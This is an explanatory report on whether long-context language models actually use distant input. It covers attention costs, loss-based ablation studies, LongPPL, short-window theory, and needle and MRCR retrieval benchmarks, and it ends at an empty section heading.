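# Do long-context language models use distant context, and can test-time training close the gap?

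## What it means for a model to use distant context

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. According to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 and the open model GLM-5.3 now all accept up to a million tokens. That is roughly eighty hours of talk, based on the transcripts of recorded Dungeons & Dragons games in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), where a session of four to five hours averages 55,000 tokens.

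Distant context is the part of the input that lies thousands of tokens or more before the point where the model must answer or predict. A model can accept a long input without using all of it. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* compared ten models with windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but gave none of them more than 128,000 tokens so that every input would fit every model. This left almost 99% of the longest window untested. Whether models use distant context also depends a good deal on what counts as use.

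### Attention and its cost

Most language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer attention is the step that lets one token draw on others. The model turns each token into three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file and the value like the contents of the file. To process token $i$, the model multiplies its query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, which gives a score for each pair. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the values in proportion:

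$$z_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{z_{i,j}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{z_{i,\ell}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

$d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the total is fixed, each token added to the input takes some weight from the rest, which is one reason a relevant passage can lose influence as the input grows. Each layer runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original model had eight per layer.

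A model does this work in two phases. In the prefill, it reads the whole input, computes keys and values for every token, and stores them in the key-value cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with the stored keys instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the input's length. With the dimensions of the 2017 model (six layers, eight heads, and 64 numbers per key and per value), it would hold 6,144 numbers per token, or about six billion for a million-token input. Current models are far larger.

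Comparing tokens is the larger burden. For an input of length $n$, full attention compares the first token with one key, the second with two, and the last with all $n$, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion per head in every layer. Sliding-window attention compares each token with only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. A window of 8,192 reduces the count to about 8 billion.

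| Input length (tokens) | Comparisons per layer and head, full attention | Same, with a window of 8,192 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 34 million | 34 million | 1 |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 1.0 billion | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 8.2 billion | 61 |

Doubling the length of a long input roughly quadruples the computation for full attention and roughly doubles it for windowed attention. Generating each new token after a million-token input takes a million comparisons per layer and head with full attention and 8,192 with the window.

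Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens for very long sequences, and noted that text outside the window could then reach the current token only through the tokens in between. Information can travel at most one window per layer, so crossing a million tokens with a window of 8,192 takes more than 120 layers. The 24-layer model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) has a window of that size, so its attention could relay information from at most about 197,000 tokens back, and that information may not still be useful when it arrives.

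### Prediction, recall and combination

"Using" distant text can mean that the text improves the model's prediction of the next token, that the model can return a detail from it, or that the model can combine many parts of it into one answer.

Researchers measure prediction with next-token loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity passed through the exponential function:

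$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Tandon and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model with windowed attention that has a loss of 2.83 on web text, or a perplexity of about 17. By this measure, a model uses distant text if removing that text raises its loss.

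Most tokens hardly need distant context. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, computed the probability of each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 in log-probability from the longer text, a rise of about sevenfold or more in probability. Most gained less than 0.5. With a cut-off as near as 64 tokens, the share that depends on text thousands of tokens back is presumably smaller still. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it mostly reflects the ones that any competent model can predict from the last sentence or two. As one might expect, it showed almost no correlation with scores on a benchmark of long-document tasks across the models Fang and colleagues compared.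 When they averaged only over the tokens that did depend on the longer text, the correlation was −0.96. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that three other groups also found that perplexity on long text fails to track comprehension.

Recall is returning an exact detail that appeared earlier in the input. It is usually measured with the needle test, in which the tester hides a fact, such as a passkey, in a long stretch of filler and asks the model for it. A model can predict text well and still fail this test. Tandon and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model that had a lower loss than its full-attention counterpart on inputs of 128,000 tokens. When a passkey was hidden in an input of that length, their model scored 0.06, against 0.99 for full attention. A passkey is only a handful of the 128,000 tokens, so getting it wrong barely changes the average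 loss.

A model that can recall distant text exactly may still use it poorly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a problem at the start of the input, essays in the middle and the question at the end. They asked the model to copy out the problem and the question in one run, and to give the answer in a separate run. With 1,000 multiple-choice problems, each padded to 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B copied out 970 without error, as many as it did without the filler, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower. The effect varies a lot between models. With a milder filler of 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and one on the multiple-choice questions, and it still got every item right in a task that asked for the sum of three variables from a list of fifty.

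Combining information from many parts of the context requires more than finding one part of it. Bertsch and colleagues filled inputs with short texts that a reader could easily sort into a few categories, then asked questions such as which category was most frequent or how the mix changed after a certain date. They removed every text that two weaker models both sorted wrongly, so sorting each remaining text is easy. Most of the models they tested still scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. A needle test would not reveal this weakness, because a model can pass it by finding one line and ignoring everything else.

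A loss curve measures how well a model predicts text, a needle score how well it recalls a specific fact, and an aggregation benchmark how well it combines information. A near-perfect needle score therefore doesn't show that a model can summarise a year of customer complaints, because that requires combining information as well as recalling it.

### The short-input control

If a model gets 40% of questions right about a 200,000-token file, it may be losing track of the file, or the questions may be ones it would get wrong even if given only the relevant page. We can't tell which from the score alone, and length and difficulty often increase together. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives the example of GraphWalks, a test in which the model must search outward from a starting point through a network of links. A longer input contains a bigger network, so the model has more to search as well as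 more to read.

A short-input control can show whether added text caused a model's failure. The same model gets the same question with only the relevant text present. If it answers the short version correctly but misses the long one, the added text caused the failure. If it misses both, the low score on the long input is not evidence about distance. Chroma, a company with a commercial interest in retrieval software, ran this control on 306 questions about chat histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens in full and about 300 when trimmed. Every model did better on the trimmed version, and a gap remained when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Du and colleagues used a similar control in their version without filler. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the same planted programming bug while increasing the surrounding code from 5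 lines to 10,000.

A model given a long input has to find the relevant part before it can reason about it, so the drop that Chroma measured combines the difficulty of searching with the effect of length itself. Du and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing the essays with blank space, and then by masking the filler so that attention could not reach it. Performance still fell, which suggests that distance itself does some harm, at least in the models they tested.

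There is also an error in the opposite direction. A model may answer correctly because it learned the fact in training, without using the input at all. *Lost in the Middle*, an early study of how models use long inputs, guarded against both errors. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports accuracy with no documents, and again with only the document that contains the answer, next to the results for 10, 20 and 30 documents. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turned these comparisons into a single fraction, the share of the possible benefit that survives in the long input:

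$$R = \frac{S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{evidence}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Two models might both score 0.60 on the long input and 0.90 on the evidence alone. If model A scores 0.10 with no text, the long input gives it 0.50 of the 0.80 gain it gets from the evidence alone, or about 63%. If model B scores 0.50 with no text, the long input gives it 0.10 of a 0.40 gain, or 25%. The fraction is meaningless when the evidence alone doesn't improve the score, and it can exceed 1 because trimming the input sometimes removes surrounding sentences that would have helped.

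A weakness of this method is that the difficulty of the short version depends on how the tester cuts it. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), the control was easier with 50-word excerpts centred on the answer than with 80-word excerpts. The choice of excerpt also changed the finding. For one model, replacing confusable passages with unrelated ones recovered 4.5 points of accuracy with the 50-word excerpts and none with the 80-word excerpts.

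This control doesn't work for tasks that require combining information. When every line of the input bears on the answer, as in many of the questions that Bertsch and colleagues wrote, there is no irrelevant text to remove, and shortening the input makes the question easier because there are fewer things to count. The best a tester can do is show that each step is easy alone and measure how performance changes as the number of steps grows. Low scores on these tasks are therefore harder to interpret than low scores on needle tests.

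A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it still performs a given task about as well as on a short input. Qin and colleagues tested four models on 6,550 questions over inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was scattered across the input but held fairly steady when it was in one place. One model can therefore have different effective context lengths for different tasks, and users cannot tell from a single figure on a product page which one applies to theirs.

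### Keeping the input in weights

Test-time training is another way for a model to retain what it has read. An ordinary model keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed while it reads, and stores the input in its key-value cache. With test-time training, the model also takes small training steps on the input as it reads, which store some of the input's information in the weights. Some versions replace full attention. Tandon and colleagues combine a window of about 8,000 tokens with weight updates, which keeps the computation per token constant regardless of input length but leaves the model no stored copy of distant text to look things up in. Other versions add to full attention. Bansal and colleagues run an ordinary prefill, keep the entire cache, and then adjust only the weights that produce the queries, so that the model searches the same stored text differently. This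 aims to improve answers, but the model must still do all the computation of full attention before the first weight update, which for a million tokens means 500 billion comparisons per layer and head.

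## Evidence from prediction loss: what changes when distant text is removed or scrambled

One way to find out whether a model uses distant text is to damage that text and see whether its predictions get worse. The experimenter picks a distance $k$, leaves the most recent $k$ tokens intact, applies some operation $f$ to everything before them, and measures the rise in next-token loss:

$$\Delta L(f,k) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(x_i \mid f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-k-1}),\, x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1}\big) \;-\; L$$

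where $L$ is the loss on the undamaged text. Cutting the older text shows how much it was worth in total. Shuffling keeps the words but destroys their order, and replacing them with a passage from another document destroys the words too. If replacement raises the loss and shuffling doesn't, the model was relying on which words occurred far back but not on how they were arranged.

### From 200 tokens to 8,000

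In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) ran these tests on LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-text value once the model had about 150 tokens of newspaper text or 250 tokens of Wikipedia. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 tokens did not change the loss, but replacing those words with random text raised it. Distant words helped the model predict nouns and verbs, but only the last ten tokens mattered for predicting determiners such as "the".

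The models had never met shuffled text in training, however, so some of any rise in loss could come from the strangeness of the input. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and treated their losses as upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with it by training a fresh model for every kind of damage. They used the GPT-2 design, a Transformer, and 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model had no extra text, one had 512 extra tokens intact, and the others had those 512 tokens in some damaged form. They then computed the share of the extra text's value that the damage destroyed:

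$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A value of 0 means the damage cost nothing, and 1 means the model might as well not have had the text.

| Damage to the 512 extra tokens | Share of value lost, next 256 tokens | Share of value lost, the 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word groups across the whole passage | 31% | 50% |
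| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the same document | 55% | 69% |

Order mattered more than the LSTM results had suggested, though mostly within short phrases. The last row counts against the idea that older text mainly tells the model what the topic is, since replacing it with earlier text on the same topic lost more than half the benefit. But these are shares of a small total benefit, as going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

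None of that text is distant by this report's standards. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested contexts of thousands of tokens, using two 490-million-parameter models that read up to 8,192 tokens of old books. One was the Routing Transformer, whose top two layers group tokens by content so that a token can attend to similar ones far back. The other used the same weights with sliding-window attention in every layer, and could draw on about 5,000 tokens. Perplexity stopped improving after 2,000 tokens of context for the Routing Transformer and after about 1,000 for the windowed model. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the older tokens barely changed the Routing Transformer's overall perplexity, and shuffling improved it slightly.

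Distant context did help with some tokens. Of roughly 220,000 tokens that Sun and colleagues scored, about 22,000 had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer's perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V". Changing the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" raised the loss on that token by more than 10. Longer context helped on novels up to about 5,000 tokens, and on magazines and reference books up to a much shorter length. But when Sun and colleagues pasted a copy of the upcoming passage into the input, both models used it if it lay within the previous 512 tokens and neither could if it lay more than 2,000 tokens back.

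### What the average hides

A flat loss curve is compatible with quite heavy use of distant text. Suppose that 2% of tokens improve by 2 nats when the model has the distant text (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) and the other 98% don't change. The mean loss falls by

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.04,$$

which lowers perplexity by about 4%. A uniform gain of 0.04 on every token, too small to notice on any of them, would give the same result. The mean cannot tell these two cases apart, and a user asking about a clause on page 3 of a contract cares a lot about which one holds.

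Extra context can also make some tokens harder to predict, which offsets gains on others. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters six long books and doubled the visible text repeatedly, from 2,000 up to 64,000 tokens. Loss fell with every doubling. For Yi-6B-200K the total decline was modest, from 2.105 to 2.015. Sun and colleagues had seen a plateau, and the results presumably differ because these models were larger and built for windows of 100,000 tokens or more. At the last doubling, 39.8% of tokens became easier for Yi to predict and 35.4% became harder.

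Hu and colleagues concluded that a large share of tokens benefit from distant text, which seems to contradict the view that only a few special tokens do. I doubt that it does, because their count includes tokens whose probability rose only slightly, and the probability of nearly as many tokens fell.

They also found that with longer input the models put more probability on their top guess whether or not it was right, so part of the fall in loss may come from higher confidence rather than from information in the added text. The gains were largest where the added text repeated the phrase the model was in the middle of predicting.

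Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, took tokens that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model predicted correctly from the full text, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points over its second choice, and looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that gave the same success. For 75–80% of them, 96 tokens of context or fewer were enough, even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The filter leaves out every token that the models got wrong, and some of those may depend on distant text that the models failed to use. Reproducing the model's whole probability distribution, not just its top choice, took noticeably longer stretches.

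A model with a short window can score well on perplexity. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), LLaMA2 had a perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer windows, although its own window was only 4,096 tokens.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

If averaging over all tokens is the problem, the remedy is to average over fewer. Fang and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, first tried this on a retrieval test, where the right tokens were known. They separated the answer tokens from the formulaic words around them. Perplexity on the answer tokens tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest hardly tracked it at all.

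Ordinary text has no marked answers, so a reference model finds the important tokens by the comparison already described, between the full text and the last $K$ tokens. It keeps a token if

$$\log p(x_i \mid \text{full}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{last } K) > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \log p(x_i \mid \text{full}) > -2.$$

The first condition selects tokens that gain a lot from the older text. The second requires a probability of at least about 13.5% with the full text, which removes tokens that are hard to predict regardless of context. Any other model's LongPPL is its perplexity on the remaining tokens. With $K$ at 4,096 and government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.90 with scores on each of two further benchmarks, LongEval and RULER. Plain perplexity had correlations of 0.24 and 0.27, which have the wrong sign.

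The choice of reference model limits LongPPL, because the score excludes any token whose dependence on distant text that model misses. Fang and colleagues also found that a model cannot serve as its own reference, because LongPPL then no longer separates strong long-context models from weak ones. A document may also have few tokens left to score. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips any document with fewer than ten, because the estimate for such documents is sometimes extreme.

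The same idea works in training. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a loss that gives a token up to five times the usual weight if the longer text makes it more probable. In the best case, accuracy on LongEval after 200 steps was 46%, compared with 24% for the ordinary loss. With scientific papers as training data, the gain was only 2 points. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how design choices affect context-window extension, reports that the ordinary loss does not correlate well with long-context ability, either in pre-training or in long-context training.

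### Why a short window is nearly optimal on average

There is a mathematical reason to expect all this. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a short window must do well on average whenever the past and the future share a limited amount of information. Their measure is the mutual information $I$, the number of nats by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the extra loss of the best possible predictor restricted to the last $\ell$ tokens, compared with one that has the entire past and knows the true probabilities. Then, on average over positions,

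$$\delta_\ell \le \frac{I}{\ell}.$$

The argument is short if the statistics of the text are the same everywhere. Imagine a predictor that starts in the middle of a text with no access to what came before. Its extra loss is $\delta_0$ on the first token, $\delta_1$ on the second, and so on. Each nat of extra loss is a nat that the token reveals about the missing past, and once the predictor has read the token it has that information. Since there are only $I$ nats to reveal,

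$$\delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{\ell-1} \le I.$$

More text never makes the best possible predictor worse, so these terms never increase with $\ell$, and $\delta_\ell$ is at most their average, $I/\ell$. If the past and future share 1,000 nats of mutual information (about 180 bytes), limiting this predictor to a window of 8,192 tokens raises its loss by at most 0.12 nats per token.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the dependencies. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats a fixed sequence of $n$ binary symbols forever. Its dependencies extend over any distance, but a window of around $\log n$ symbols is enough to identify the current position in the sequence.

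The theorem does not guarantee good predictions of rare but important tokens. For example, a 128,000-token input might start with a random seven-digit passkey that the model must repeat at the end. A predictor without access to the start has to guess, which adds a loss of $\ln 10^7 \approx 16$ nats. Spread over 128,000 tokens, that is 0.00013 nats per token, far too little to notice in a loss of 2 or 3. The short-window predictor is nearly optimal on average but almost always gets the passkey wrong. A model can therefore match full attention on loss and still fail tests with planted facts, as the test-time-trained model of Tandon and colleagues did.

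Sharan and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They wrote that, for language, the theorem is a kind of negative result about using average error as a measure. They suggested scoring only chosen positions or giving more credit for predicting less common words. LongPPL is close to the first suggestion.

The theorem also concerns the best possible short-window predictor, which may be impossible to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a simple table of what follows each three-token sequence would need 125 trillion rows. Sharan and colleagues showed that, under a standard kind of hardness assumption, no efficient method can in general avoid needing an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window length.

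### How far dependencies reach in English

Whether $I$ is limited for English is an open question. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that its uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. The loss fell partly because the models could predict more tokens with near certainty given longer context, and partly because they predicted all the others slightly better.

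Such a curve could in principle be an artifact of the model, so Scheibner and colleagues also measured the text directly, without a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given separation and found weak but real correlations thousands of characters apart. In web text these decayed very slowly, roughly as the separation to the power −0.12. On Wikipedia they were smaller and seemed to drop off faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

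These results bear on the theorem's premise that $I$ is finite. The extra losses $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$ add up to $I$, so if they shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, as an earlier reading of Shannon's data suggested, $I$ is infinite for an endless text. A short window may still do well on average, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Ten thousand characters is only about 2,000 tokens, which barely counts as distant context. It is also unclear whether the slow decline comes from the model picking up specific links across thousands of characters or from it gradually refining its estimate of what kind of document it is reading. Scheibner and colleagues lean towards specific links, because the second explanation would require very little uncertainty per character once the kind of document is known. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits the same curves with a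 version of the second explanation, in which the reader infers hidden variables that govern the text, and finds equally good fits over a wide range of settings. The loss curves alone are probably not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Training on longer contexts

Developers also have to choose how long training sequences should be, and the evidence on that is mixed. *LongNet* (2023), which introduced a sparser form of attention, reports that test loss fell as training sequences grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

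Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain why the gain might reverse. They split the loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(\ell) = \underbrace{R(\ell)}_{\text{best possible with } \ell \text{ tokens}} + \underbrace{E(\ell)}_{\text{shortfall of the trained model}}$$

The first part falls as $\ell$ grows, but by less and less. The second rises, because a function of more tokens is harder to learn from the same data, so at some length the two effects balance. Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 6 layers instead of 12, on 200 million to 750 million tokens and found a best context length for every amount of data. Beyond that length, adding text raised the validation loss, even when the text was relevant. The best length grew with the amount of training data, so we can infer little about the best length for a commercial model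 from these small ones.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, ran a larger version, training models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, each at least 65,536 tokens long. They varied only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests was lowest at a window of about 8,192 tokens and rose with longer windows. Accuracy on language-understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at about 2,048. The pattern held at all four model sizes.

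Their explanation is that a model can lower its training loss either by storing a fact in its weights or by learning to look it up in the input, and long windows make looking it up easier. As support, they report that both the initial gain and the later decline disappeared in a control where the sequences were equally long but contained no useful long-range text. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions accompanied by eight documents. Models fine-tuned with a larger share of relevant documents did better when tested with documents that supported the right answer, but worse when tested with no documents or misleading ones.

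However, the tests in the pre-training experiment contained no long inputs. They show that a long training window can make a model somewhat worse at short text, but not whether it makes the model better at using long text. The comparison also fixed the amount of training at 10 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. Uzunoglu and colleagues point to two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, whose long-context versions do worse than their short-context versions on ordinary short tasks, which suggests that this harm is not limited to small models.

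Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, measured the other side of the trade. They trained models first on 4,000-token sequences and then on 32,000-token sequences, and scored them with LongPPL, so that only tokens depending on text more than 4,000 tokens back counted. Across 109 combinations of model size and training amount, from 31 million to 821 million parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into vectors), the loss on those tokens followed

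$$\log(\text{LongPPL}) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D_s^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D_l^{\gamma}} + d,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_s$ and $D_l$ are the amounts of short-sequence and long-sequence training. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest to within 2%. The fitted $d$ is negative, which would eventually imply a loss below zero, so the formula can only hold over a limited range. Within that range more long-sequence training kept helping, up to about 100 billion tokens for the largest model, and scores on RULER rose along with it.

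Qiao and colleagues added long-sequence training to short-sequence training and scored only tokens that need distant text. Uzunoglu and colleagues kept total training fixed, made the sequences longer, and used tests that contain no distant text. The same model could show both results, and a developer who tracked only the ordinary loss would see the harm from the longer window but miss most of the benefit.

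## Evidence from planted facts: from one needle to eight near-identical ones

A needle test can catch recall failures that don't show up in the average loss. The tester invents the planted fact, so the model can't know it from training. The tester can also vary the length of the text, the position of the fact or the wording of the question while holding the others fixed. Between 2023 and 2026, testers made the task harder mainly by making the fact harder to distinguish from the surrounding text.

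### A single needle

The developer Greg Kamradt popularized the test in 2023. His needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and his filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham. Kamradt lengthened the filler up to 128,000 tokens, the limit of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and placed the sentence at different positions in it. Recall began to fall above about 73,000 tokens, mostly when the sentence was in the first half of the text but not at the very beginning.

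This test is easy because nothing else in Graham's essays is about Dolores Park and the question repeats most of the needle's words, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. Failing it is therefore more informative than passing it, which proves little. The test-time-trained model of Tandon and colleagues failed the passkey test, which is about as easy.

A model can fail this test even when it is able to find the planted fact. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic with a window of 200,000 tokens, answered only 27% of such questions correctly. When its developers started its answer for it with a line introducing the most relevant sentence in the context, accuracy rose to 98%. They explained that the model had been reluctant to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place.

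By early 2024, single-needle tests no longer distinguished the leading models. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro retrieved more than 99.7% of needles from inputs of up to a million tokens.

### Where the needle lies

*Lost in the Middle* measured the effect of position more strictly. It gave the model questions that people had typed into Google, each with 20 short documents, only one of which contained the answer. The other 19 were on topic because a search system had ranked them as relevant. The researchers then changed only where the document with the answer appeared in the list. The question and the length stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from position.

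GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right document came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It answered 56.1% correctly with no documents and 88.3% with only the right document. By the fraction Xia proposed, the model kept 61% of the possible benefit when the right document came first and 22% when it came last. When the right document came tenth, the model did slightly worse than with no documents.

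The 20 documents came to only about 4,000 tokens, so this was an effect of position within a fairly short input, and the models are now old. Some newer models still show it. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted a paragraph of invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie humaine*, which is about two million tokens long, and asked 30 questions at a time. They tested ten input lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's window, with the paragraph at ten depths in each. Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat returned the facts almost perfectly at every depth. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through. On questions that required an inference from the facts, Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy was lowest in the middle, at close to 50%, and recovered towards the end.

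Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter inputs by having segments of the novels summarised down to the target length. The short and long versions therefore differ in style as well as length, which confounds comparisons across lengths but not across depths.

### More needles and fewer shared words

*RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) made the filler resemble the needle. In one task, every line of the input assigns a number to a different word, and the model must return the number for a given word. Other tasks assign several numbers to the same word and ask for all of them, or make the model follow a chain in which each variable takes its value from the one before. The benchmark has 13 tasks, including some that require counting words across the whole input. A program generates the items, so a tester can produce the same task at any length.

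Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and nearly all of them could find a single needle. The researchers defined a model's longest usable input as the longest at which it still scored at least 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama-2-7B on 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens and met this threshold up to 64,000. LWM-7B accepted a million but missed the threshold even at 4,000. But the threshold is fixed, so a weak model can miss it because the tasks are too hard for it at any length.

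In all of these tests, the question still shares words with the fact. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed that overlap. One of its needles says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, but the word "Dresden" doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to connect the two to find the needle.

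The short inputs serve as the control. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly on them, so it could make the connections, but at 32,000 tokens its score fell to about 70%. Ten of the 12 models that Modarressi and colleagues first tested scored less than half of their short-input result at that length, although all of them accepted at least 128,000 tokens. Writing out their reasoning raised the models' scores but did not remove the decline. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. Still, the size of the drop shows how much word matching had contributed to the earlier scores.

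Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models at increasing input lengths, using several needles that answered the same question but matched its wording to different degrees. Accuracy fell faster with length when the wording matched less closely. The study also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs.

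In Chroma's tests, the models also found the needle more often when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences into random order. This happened consistently across the 18 models. It is unclear why, since one might expect a needle to stand out more in an essay that makes sense. At the least, the choice of filler can change a needle score even when the needle, the question and the length are the same.

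### Eight near-identical items

In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the filler resembles the needle about as closely as it can. Google introduced the test in its report on Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI later published the version that most laboratories now use. The input is a long artificial conversation of requests for short pieces of writing, each followed by the piece. Some of the requests are identical, but the texts that follow them differ. At the end, the model must reproduce one of these texts, identified only by its position among them.

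Mai and Attia give an example about poems on tapirs. With eight needles, an item of that kind looks like this:

| Place in the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Near the start | A request for a poem about tapirs, then poem 1 |
| Scattered through the rest | Seven more identical requests, followed by poems 2 to 8, among a large number of requests for other pieces on other subjects |
| The end | An instruction to write the string aYooSG8CQg and then the 6th poem about tapirs |
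| Answer that earns full marks | The string, followed by poem 6 exactly as it appeared |

A model can find the eight poems by matching words, but it cannot pick out the sixth that way, because all eight follow the same request. It has to keep track of the poems' order as well as their content across hundreds of thousands of tokens, and then copy that poem in full.

The random string checks that the model is following the instruction, and an answer without it scores zero. A program compares every other answer with the correct text and computes

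$$s = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches that the two texts share and $T$ is the total number of characters in both. If the correct poem has 1,000 characters and the model copies the first 750 and stops, the score is $2 \times 750 / 1{,}750 \approx 0.86$. The published figure is the average over all items, often multiplied by 100. A score of 78 can therefore mean that the model reproduced 78% of the texts perfectly and got nothing for the rest, or that it made smaller errors in many of them.

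Low scores also need a baseline. Suppose a model finds all eight poems but has no idea of their order and picks one at random. It will be right one time in eight, and a wrong poem will still earn a little credit for chance overlaps. If that credit averages 0.1, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.1 \approx 0.21.$$

A score of about 20 is thus what one would expect from a model that knows what it is looking for and cannot count.

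### Scores near a million tokens in 2026

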